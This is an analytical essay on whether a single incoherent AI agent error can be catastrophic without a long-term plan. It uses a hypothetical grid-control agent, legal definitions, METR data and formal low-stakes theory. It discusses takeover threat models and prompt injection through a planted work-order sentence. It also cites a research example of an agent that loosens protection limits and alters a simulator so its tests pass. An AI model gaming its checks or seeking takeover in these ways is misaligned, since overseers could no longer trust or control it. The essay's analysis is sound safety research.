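# Whether a single incoherent AI failure can be catastrophic without sustained goal pursuit

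## What is in dispute, and what counts as a catastrophe

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI system must follow a long, coherent plan to cause a catastrophe. Some think it must, and that an isolated glitch, however damaging, is an ordinary accident. Others think one wrong action is enough if someone has put the system where one action can do enormous damage. The answer changes what people need to check before they let an AI system run something important. If a catastrophe requires a plan, they mainly need to find out whether the system has aims of its own and can carry them out. But if one action is enough, even a system with no aims can be too dangerous for that role.

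Most of the systems in question are AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. In an agent, software passes the model's output to a command line, a database or a control system, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the job ends. This means that a wrong command from an agent gets run, whereas a chatbot would only show it to a person.

An *incoherent failure* is a wrong action that serves no stable goal of the system and often would not recur if someone ran the system again. (Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ.) *Sustained goal pursuit* means many actions over time, chosen and corrected to bring about one outcome. The correction is important because it leads a system to try another route when it meets an obstacle, whereas a glitch would end there.

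An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has chosen in order to make a system fail. It may look ordinary to a person, like a sentence in a supplier's email or a photograph with a few altered pixels. The resulting failures fit these terms a little awkwardly, because the attacker has a goal even if the system has none, and the failure may recur every time the attacker sends the input. In this debate they usually count as glitches, because the system itself is not working towards anything.

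### The two claims

The long-plan claim is strongest for *takeover*, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control that humans cannot reverse. A system would plausibly have to run copies of itself on computers its developer does not control, obtain money or hardware, hold people off while it did so, and keep winning after they noticed. The steps depend on one another, and people push back between them. Suppose a takeover needed only five steps, and a random error had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accomplishing each. The chance of all five would be (1/1000)^5, or one in 10^15. These figures are illustrative, but chances multiply like this whenever the errors are unconnected, and a plan would connect them. An adversarial input does not change this much, because it gives the attacker only one bad response. The rest of the takeover would still have to come from the system's own goals or from a human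 with a plan.

Defenders of the single-action claim can grant all of this, because their claim is about harm, which depends on what an action affects. A *destructive command* is an instruction that deletes, overwrites, shuts down or releases something and is hard or impossible to undo. It has the same effect whether or not the sender meant it. These cases do involve the coordination that the long-plan claim requires, but engineers supplied it years earlier. They built a dam or a payment system whose many parts respond to one instruction, so the agent only has to send one wrong instruction to cause the harm.

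In a comment on *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), an essay on training systems to avoid disastrous mistakes, the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that this needs explicit work. He thought even a fairly weak agent would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice, so long as it was corrigible, which means roughly that it accepts correction from people. He still thought stronger guarantees would be better. His argument is persuasive when the agent can foresee the consequences of its actions, but much less so for slips. An agent that has confused two pieces of equipment may not know that it is about to cause a blackout, even if it knows that blackouts are bad.

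As stated, the two claims are compatible, since a glitch could kill a hundred people even if it could not produce a takeover. They seem to contradict each other because both sides use the word "catastrophe", often to mean different things.

### A test case: the grid agent

A hypothetical case makes the definitions easier to compare. A company runs the high-voltage grid for a region of four million people. It buys an agent built on a large commercial language model to write and repair the control room's software, such as the scripts that collect readings from substations. The agent also issues switching commands, which open and close circuit breakers so that crews can work safely on a line and then return it to service. When a work order comes in, the agent reads the state of the network, drafts a sequence of commands, sends them one by one, checks the readings and closes the order. Engineers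 don't approve individual commands, because that would use up most of the time the agent saves.

Most wrong commands in this setting are recoverable. If the agent opens the wrong breaker, some customers may lose power until somebody closes it. A few are not. Closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working can kill the crew, and connecting a large generator out of step with the grid can wreck the generator. The agent needs no motive to make either mistake. It might mix up two lines with similar names, or an attacker might have planted a sentence in a work order that leads it to the wrong line.

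### How bad is a catastrophe?

The events that people call catastrophes in this debate fall at roughly four levels:

1. **The ruin of one firm.** The agent destroys the grid company's records, or causes an outage whose liabilities bankrupt it.
2. **Mass casualties, or a billion dollars of damage.** This is the level at which American lawmakers have set their thresholds.
3. **The collapse of a society.** Power, food supply, payments and public order fail together, for so long that people cannot restore them by ordinary means.
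4. **Permanent loss of human control.** This is takeover.

These levels are very unevenly spaced. A long blackout affecting four million people could plausibly cost a billion dollars, which is $250 per person. The step from there to the collapse of a society is far larger, perhaps from dozens of deaths to millions. Either of the top two levels could also occur without the other, since a society could collapse with no AI system in charge of anything, and AI systems could take control of a society that kept working normally.

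One wrong command from the grid agent could ruin the company, and in bad conditions it could kill dozens of people. It could not by itself cause permanent loss of human control, because even the worst blackout would not leave an AI system governing anything. The long-plan claim is therefore strong about takeover and weak about mass casualties. The main disagreement is about societal collapse, where the answer depends on how far the damage spreads. Whether it is true that "a glitch can't be catastrophic" depends on which of the four kinds of catastrophe the speaker means, and it may be true in a sense that doesn't address the risks a grid company faces.

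### What the law counts

The European Union has set the lowest legal threshold. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

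Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident can qualify regardless of intent. A malfunction includes any function of the system that does not perform as intended, and the Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and "unexpected system behaviour". The causal test is whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction, and indirect causes count. An accidental wrong command can therefore qualify, depending on its result. If the grid agent blacks out the region for six hours and a patient at home dies when a ventilator stops, that death is enough. If everyone survives and the power comes back, the case is weaker. The outage may well be serious, since the Commission counts an imminent threat to life through the loss of basic supplies, but the disruption must also be irreversible, and a blackout that ends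 is not. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct and the permanent disablement of a power substation that would take years to replace, so a command that destroys such a substation would qualify even without casualties.

Under the guidance, a causal link counts only if the system was used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. If a company connects a general coding agent to its switchgear against the supplier's instructions and the agent causes a failure, the supplier may have nothing to report.

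The European definition of a "serious incident" may not cover the ruin of a firm. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects. If so, an agent that put an ordinary company out of business by wiping its databases might not cause a serious incident, because it damaged nothing physical and the company was not critical infrastructure. The Commission has partly filled this gap for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models by reading "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is not obvious that an accidental deletion counts as one.

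In Europe, the duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation of July 2026 moved the compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. A grid company would need legal advice on whether its supplier's duty to report incidents was also delayed.

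California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a much higher bar and adds a different kind of condition. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". This part of the definition fits the single-action claim, since one incident suffices and the thresholds don't require a plan.

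The added condition is that the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

Suppose the grid agent misreads a work order, opens the wrong breakers during a heatwave, and 60 people die. It has not helped anyone build a weapon. Nor has it evaded anyone's control, because it used the access its operators gave it. A human dispatcher who made the same mistake would hardly have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft, which generally require intent or something close to it. (Involuntary manslaughter would be a closer charge, but it is not on the list.) That leaves "cyberattack", which the statute does not define and which is a strained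 term for a mistaken command sent through the proper channel. On a plain reading, then, an accidental command that kills 60 people falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The argument for "cyberattack" would be stronger if an attacker had planted the misleading sentence in the work order, even though the blackout and the deaths would be the same. Excluding the accident is odd, because the legislature's own findings at the start of the statute list malfunctions alongside malicious uses as a source of catastrophic risk.

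SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. One type is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. The statute does not define loss of control. A regulator who reads the phrase broadly might apply it to the grid agent, but a developer's lawyers would have a good argument that an error within the agent's permissions is not loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that California amend the category to include any damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm results. The recommendation suggests that the present text does not clearly cover such events.

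The answer is the same under New York's RAISE Act because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It shortens the reporting time for critical safety incidents to 72 hours, and its findings leave out California's mention of malfunctions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

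The contrast extends beyond these three texts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, finds that all current US state bills define catastrophic risk by high casualty or dollar thresholds, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. The state definitions may not last, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

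These definitions determine who must report what, but they are a poor guide to whether a deployment is safe enough. An American grid company could correctly establish that its agent poses no "catastrophic risk" under state law and still be running a system that could kill 60 people by mistake.

### The technical sense

In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a behaviour is catastrophic if it is unacceptable even when it happens very rarely and the system does what its users want the rest of the time. The definition does not depend on the number of deaths. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviours as those that "must never occur in the real world". In its example, an engineering assistant receives a project description and suggests an action, and a second program, the catastrophe detector,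 checks whether that action would result in large-scale harm. An input is catastrophic if it would lead to catastrophic behaviour. Such an input can be adversarial, or it can be an innocent one that nobody had tried before.

This definition does not mention motive, and the researchers wanted it for a practical reason. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides alignment into two main problems, a division he credits to Paul Christiano. The first is that people often cannot tell whether a powerful system's output is good, which makes the system hard to train. The second is robustness. In Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, stakes are low when nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, and the robustness problem then disappears. "Catastrophe" refers to the problem that remains when people do care about a single decision,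 and a system can have this problem even if it has learned exactly the right objective on average.

For the grid company, the technical definition is the most useful because the company can choose for itself what counts as a catastrophe. A natural choice is any breach of the rule "Never energise a line while a crew is working on it." A breach might kill one person, which is far below California's threshold and nowhere near the collapse of a society, but no amount of good performance otherwise would make it acceptable. Under this definition, the single-action claim is almost trivially true of any system that can break such a rule in one step. How often the system would do so, and whether anything would stop it, remain open questions.

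### Output, action, episode

A "single failure" could mean one output, one action or one episode. An *output* is what the model produces at one step, such as the text of a switching command. An *action* is an output that takes effect, such as a command that opens a breaker. An *episode* is the whole run, from the arrival of the work order to its closing, and may contain hundreds of actions. In the Alignment Research Center's example, each suggested action is judged separately. California's "single incident" could consist of one action or several thousand.

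Whether failures are counted by episode, action or output changes how safe a system looks. Suppose the grid agent sends one unrecoverable wrong command in every million, each episode contains 200 commands, and the company runs 50 episodes a day. Counted by episode, the agent is free of such errors 99.98 per cent of the time. But it sends 10,000 commands a day, so on average it sends an unrecoverable one every 100 days. If an automatic check blocks nine out of ten such commands before they are sent, the agent produces one as an output every ten days on average. A supplier's reliability figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier says which unit it counts.

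Whether there is an error can also depend on whether the unit is the action or the episode. An agent that opens the wrong breaker, notices the reading and closes the breaker two seconds later has taken a wrong action, but the episode may still be a good one. An agent might also take three lines out of service for three different crews, following the rules for each line, and leave a town with no supply. The episode is then a failure even though no single command was wrong. Because such a failure requires several actions, it can look planned even though the agent was not trying to cut off the town.

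The units are hardest to apply to the grid agent's other job, writing code. Suppose it writes a script with one wrong line, an error it would probably not make if it wrote the script again. As an output, this is a textbook incoherent failure. But the control room saves the script and runs it every night, so the same error recurs at every substation the script controls until someone catches it. An engineer who saw only the actions would find them as consistent as if someone had intended them.

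## Testing the claim that only sustained goal pursuit is dangerous

People usually state the long-plan claim in a sentence or two, without the argument behind it. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe takes many actions that fit together over time, while people try to stop them.
2. A system's actions fit together in this way only if it plans them and then sticks to the plan.
3. An incoherent failure is not part of any such plan.
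4. Therefore an incoherent failure cannot cause a catastrophe.

An incoherent failure lacks a plan by definition. Testing the claim therefore means checking whether a catastrophe requires many coordinated actions, and whether that coordination has to come from the system's own planning.

### What seeking power requires

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would have to be true of an AI system for it to rationally try to take over the world. Some of his conditions concern its abilities as an agent. It must be able to search over plans, choose one and carry it out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, because a language model might be able to plan well and still produce a particular output without weighing the consequences. It needs *execution coherence*, meaning that its later behaviour is consistent enough to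 carry out the plan it chose. People often lack this, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Its search must also include takeover plans, whereas someone going to fetch a coffee doesn't normally consider seizing world power to make sure of getting it.

His other conditions concern the system's motivations. Its goals must include outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then serve those goals. The system must also rank a takeover attempt above its best harmless option. That ranking depends on the chance of success, the system's aversion to the steps involved, and how bad a failed attempt would be.

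A slip by the grid agent meets almost none of these conditions. If the agent confuses two lines with similar names and closes the wrong breaker, it did not choose the outcome and would probably act differently on the next order, so it is not seeking takeover. But Carlsmith's list gives conditions for seeking power, from takeover down to milder forms such as resisting shutdown, not conditions for doing damage. The agent needs only permission to send commands and one well-formed command to close a breaker on a line where a crew is working.

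Other sceptics doubt that AI systems would want power enough to take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the stronger claim that many agents would pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. He finds the leading arguments for the stronger claim unconvincing. Money would help him with many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank to get it. If he is right, takeover is less likely than many people fear. But his argument would show that AI systems are nearly safe to deploy anywhere only if sustained pursuit were the only danger, and an agent with no interest in power can still make a dangerous mistake, such as mixing up two lines.

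Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that a useful system might need very little coherence. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if–then reflexes, which tidies a house reliably but never looks for new ways to do it and has no tendency to become more coherent. She considers how much goal-directedness a disaster requires to be an empirical question. Seizing control probably requires a lot, but a destructive command may require none, since a reflex machine wired to a substation could kill the crew just as well.

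Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, came close to the sceptical view in 2021. Commenting in the Alignment Newsletter on a research agenda he had co-written, he conceded that "existentially catastrophic failures will likely require competent sequential decision making agents". The agenda covered ordinary deep learning as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and he was explaining that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside simple reinforcement-learning test environments. His remark also covers only existential failures, and he hedged it with "likely".

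In the same comment, Hendrycks wrote that models "accidentally going off the rails" pose an existential risk if they are powerful enough. The two remarks are consistent if the accident starts the competent behaviour. He worried that agents that became unreliable in extreme situations might begin to optimise hard for the wrong thing. For example, the grid agent might misread a work order as an instruction to keep one line live whatever happens, then spend the next hundred commands skilfully working around every obstacle to that. If the company ran the same order again, the agent would probably read it correctly. The misreading is a glitch, but the agent then pursues a goal for the rest of the episode. So even if every catastrophe required goal pursuit, a glitch could still cause one.

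### The arithmetic of long plans

Execution coherence is the hardest of Carlsmith's conditions for an error-prone system to meet. If a plan has *n* steps and each step independently has probability *e* of going fatally wrong, the chance of completing the plan is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step plan about 0.004 per cent of the time.

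| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a system makes fatal errors at a rate of *e* per step, its chance of success falls to one half after roughly 0.69/*e* steps, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent. A system with an error rate anywhere near that will not complete a takeover that needs thousands of dependent steps, even if takeover is its goal.

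But the formula only gives the chance that the agent finishes the plan. At the same 1 per cent error rate, 63 per cent of 100-step runs contain at least one error, and any of those errors might do damage. Most will be harmless, and the cumulative risk from the rare harmful ones needs a separate estimate. Still, unreliability makes an agent more prone to accidents as well as worse at takeover. It also does little to prevent harm that takes a single step, because with *n* = 1 the agent completes the step 99 per cent of the time.

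### Repair, dependence and longer tasks

In this arithmetic, every error is fatal, but agents notice and repair many of their errors. If an agent repairs 90 per cent of its mistakes, an error rate of 1 per cent becomes an effective rate of 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 to 37 per cent. This ability was already improving in early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 agent and a newer agent. The newer agent adapted much better to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

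An agent's ability to correct its mistakes helps it carry out a long plan more than it protects a crew working on a power line. If the agent loses access to one computer, it can look for another, but if it energises the line by mistake, noticing afterwards is too late to protect the crew.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters a great deal. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no fatal errors and the other half have a fatal error rate of 2 per cent per step. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but the agent completes a 1,000-step plan about half the time, because the error-free runs all succeed. A prediction based only on the average rate would be 0.004 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than 10,000.

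METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length here means how long a human expert needs, which may be very different from how long the agent runs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work a task requires. Each agent would then have a half-life, the added task length that halves its chance of success. His model predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The METR paper had found a bigger gap, with 80 per cent horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50 per cent ones. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes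 on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves cannot support that conclusion either. The same curve would appear if the risk stayed constant within every task and some tasks were harder than others, as in the example with smooth and rough runs. The risk could even be rising within tasks. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The models did worse on those steps in the longer version every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the risk accelerates, and it advises operators to plan for less than the simple formula predicts.

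Researchers do not agree on whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. An operator who measures *e* on short tasks and puts it into the formula could get a result that is far too high or far too low.

Meanwhile, the error rate keeps falling. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a job takes 500 actions, an agent that completes it half the time has an unrepaired error rate of about 0.14 per cent per action. METR's 2025 paper estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable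 Tasks* (2026), which puts the doubling time at four months.

The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because few people have done the longest tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling times, but that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Real work may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times longer than those OpenAI has recorded in its internal work.

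A takeover would be much more like messy real work than a coding test, because people would resist it and no automatic check would show whether a step had succeeded. Agents are still weaker at this kind of task. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of the designs useful. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. The accumulation of errors over long plans therefore still provides some protection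 against takeover, but that protection is weakening and may not last.

### A formal argument that random behaviour is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the sceptical side. It mainly argues that a very capable agent with a slightly wrong objective will cause a disaster. It also argues that, under the conditions it assumes, simple or random behaviour is safe, and that catastrophic risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

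Marklund and colleagues model a designer, an agent and an environment. A true reward function *r*\* scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The designer cannot write these preferences down exactly, so the agent receives an approximation, the proxy reward *r̂*. The agent knows how the environment works and chooses the policy (a rule for selecting actions) with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues decide when the result is catastrophic by comparing it with two reference points.

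One baseline is the performance of an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. A typical example is an untrained neural network with random settings. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot will fall over and lie there. The *contemporary value*, *V*₀, is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve. It is meant to represent the value of the designer's starting point, before any AI is in use.

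The other reference point is the outcome when a fully competent agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot maximising a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to people. The best expected true reward from an unrelated objective is called the *primordial value*, *V̄*.

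Marklund and colleagues then set a *safety threshold*, *V*†, between the two and count performance below it as catastrophic. The threshold can lie anywhere from *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 to *V*₀, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward in the unrelated-objective case.

Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

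I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, applied here to *V*† and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The value of *p* is the highest chance, for any outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, with each chance averaged over possible environments. The formula divides by *p* because any one safe outcome the designer identifies will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

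Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. The requirement is hopeless to meet only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than this. The researchers think they are, and suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

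The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a very similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement can remain just as large. They leave open what happens when developers stop training a system before deployment. Most AI agents in use are developed this way, and they may not be maximising anything.

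For the question of glitches, the theorem's main limitation is that it is about competent agents with the wrong objective. The safety of random behaviour follows from the definition of the threshold rather than from the theorem, because the threshold can never be higher than *V*₀, the value that the best uninformed policy achieves. The researchers support this definition with examples, including one about an energy grid.

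In their example, a utility company uses a coding agent to develop and maintain the software that manages its grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it did before. If it acts at random, it may cause "small hiccups", but even getting a pull request (a proposed code change) accepted by the company would take considerable skill. Now suppose the agent is very capable and its proxy reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

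This account convincingly explains how competence can be dangerous. But it supports the claim that incompetence is safe only because the company must accept the agent's pull request before it can affect the grid. The test-case agent faces no similar check before it can operate the breakers.

### The revised definition

In November 2026 the same researchers published a new definition, which gives the sceptics less support. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces both reference points. *Baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has no connection to human preferences and follows the simplest possible pattern. The paper's example of orthogonal value comes from the computer game Minecraft, in which a player may spend a long time building a city out of blocks.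 If the game filled the world with random blocks, the player would lose the city and everything else they cared about.

They then measure how far an agent's performance falls from baseline towards orthogonal value. A performance *V* is *η-catastrophic*, for some *η* between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ *η* × (orthogonal value) + (1 − *η*) × (baseline value).

In a toy example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly worse than baseline, so it is harmful but hardly catastrophic.

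This definition depends on how much of the benefit of past human work the agent undoes, regardless of its competence or goals, and the agent could undo that work by mistake. Marklund and colleagues dropped their earlier reference point, a competent agent with an unrelated objective, because it relied on facts about the environment that are not obvious. They also concede that random actions could be very harmful in some environments, although a player acting randomly in Minecraft would change almost nothing. Random actions would be harmful, for example, in a control room where every button opened a different floodgate.

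Both definitions judge an agent by its average performance, so they can miss rare accidents. Suppose a power grid is worth 100 without the agent and 0 if it is completely lost. The agent raises the value to 101 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and destroys the grid in the remaining case. Its average performance is 100.9, which is better than the baseline. Under the November definition, this agent is beneficial on average and not catastrophic to any degree, yet few companies would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the grid. The definition does suit the problem it was made for, which is an agent that reliably pursues the wrong thing.

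### Why a glitch is not a random policy

Even if random policies are safe in a given setting, glitches may not be, because a competent agent that errs once is very different from an agent that acts at random.

An uninformed policy, by definition, has no information about its environment. The grid agent knows the names of the breakers, the format of the commands and the current state of the network, and it has the credentials to operate the equipment. When it makes a mistake, one of these things goes wrong and the others still work. Suppose the region has 500 breakers, each with a six-character code of letters and digits. A grid agent that has confused two lines still enters a real code every time, while someone typing six characters at random would hit one about once in four million tries and would still need the password and the right command.

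The same is true of people. Unlike a passer-by, a power-grid dispatcher with twenty years' experience could do serious damage by misreading one line of a switching order, because the company has given the dispatcher access to the controls and the dispatcher knows how to use them.

The pull request in the researchers' example works the same way. Reviewers reject random code but accept competent code, including the occasional change with a mistake in it. They probably check less carefully once an agent has been right for months. Companies also tend to give more access to agents that perform well. If an agent's error rate falls by a factor of 10 but the company lets it control 20 times as many breakers, the expected damage could double.

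This also complicates the advice Marklund and colleagues draw from their theorems, which is to limit an agent's capabilities until someone finds a better solution. Such limits should make an agent less likely to pursue a bad objective skillfully. But an agent that knows less about the grid may mistake one line for another more often, so the company would also have to reduce the agent's access.

Skill also helps an agent catch its own errors, which is why the arithmetic of long plans underestimates agents' chances of success. But catching an error prevents harm only if the agent does so before the command takes effect, or if someone can reverse the command in time, as they often can.

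A better reply is that engineers expect mistakes and design systems to survive them. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment, and in a well-designed grid no single switching error should bring down the whole region. Where that holds, the sceptic's conclusion is correct, but because of the relays rather than the agent's lack of goals. Without the relays, a single error could bring down the region even if the agent never made plans.

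### Which conclusion survives

The argument remains strong for takeover. A glitch can affect only what the system can already reach, whereas a system pursuing a goal can extend its reach by getting more passwords, computers or money, and can try again when it fails. The main exceptions are a glitch that sets off sustained pursuit, as with the misread work order, and an attacker who supplies the plan.

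The argument is much weaker for destruction, because its opening premise is false wherever people have already connected many things to one command. Societal collapse would require far more damage than one command normally causes, so the sceptics may well be right about collapse wherever the damage stays contained.

Tests for plans and hidden goals therefore give the grid company useful evidence about takeover. Experiments on how models fail may show how often an agent's errors are slips and how often they form a consistent pattern. But neither can establish that a single wrong command would be harmless, because that depends on which breakers the agent can operate and what happens when one closes.

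## Deciding whether a deployment is high-stakes or low-stakes

One wrong command can do far more harm in some deployments than in others, so an operator needs a way to measure that potential harm. Paul Christiano provided one in 2021 with his formal definition of low stakes. The definition uses a few quantities, and an operator can at least estimate the two that matter most.

### Christiano's definition

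An AI system receives a series of inputs, x[1] to x[T], and gives an output for each one, y[1] to y[T], where T is the number of decisions in the deployment. For the grid agent, x[t] might be a work order and the latest network readings, and y[t] the switching command it sends in response.

The utility of an output y at step t, U[t](y), is the expected value of the future if the system gives that output and is then aligned at every later step, meaning that it does what people would want. U[t] therefore leaves out any harm that good behaviour could still prevent or repair. Suppose the grid agent opens the wrong breaker and cuts off power to a village. An aligned agent would notice the reading at the next step and close the breaker again, so the village would lose power for only a few seconds. If the agent instead closes a breaker onto a line where a crew is working, no later action can undo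 the harm to the crew.

The bound ρ is the largest possible difference in utility between two outputs at the same step. Since U[t] assumes aligned behaviour at every later step, ρ measures how much one failure can matter without sustained pursuit of a goal. The dispute about glitches is then about whether ρ can be catastrophically large. Engineers can investigate that by looking at breakers, payment limits and permissions, without knowing the agent's goals.

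The *latency*, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what has happened. More exactly, the developers can train on all data up to step t before the system makes decision t + k. The product ρk is therefore the most damage the system could do before retraining.

Christiano's low-stakes goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

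O(ρk√T).

The O means "up to some constant factor". Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks as the deployment goes on. If the constant is 1, that loss is ρk/√T.

### Where the bound comes from

Christiano argued for the bound in the simplest case, where k = 1. The first part of the argument is bookkeeping. Suppose a deployment would be worth $100 if the system were aligned throughout. Its first decision is a poor one, and even with aligned behaviour from then on the deployment would now be worth only $98. The second decision is fine. The third brings the value down to $93. The total loss is $7, which is the sum of the losses at the three steps ($2, $0 and $5). This always works, because the value that remains after one decision is the same as the value available just before the next:

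U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]),

where y\* is the output an aligned system would have given.

The same arithmetic applies to a system carrying out a plan. A plan that destroyed a billion dollars in 1,000 decisions must include at least one decision that cost a million dollars or more by itself. If no decision can cost more than $500, 1,000 decisions cannot destroy more than $500,000, whatever the system is trying to do. But the $500 limit has to hold in every situation the system can get itself into, including ones where it has obtained someone else's password.

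The second part of the argument is about training. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little after each example. If the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the total loss from learning on the job provably grows only with √T. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, so Christiano could not prove the bound for them. He still expected something similar to hold if gradient descent could find an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one, and he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. He also assumed at first that the trainers could calculate U[t] exactly. Nobody can, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear, and he accepted that a real method would have to aim for something weaker. The bound is therefore a target for researchers, and no supplier can guarantee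 it today.

### Two deployments compared

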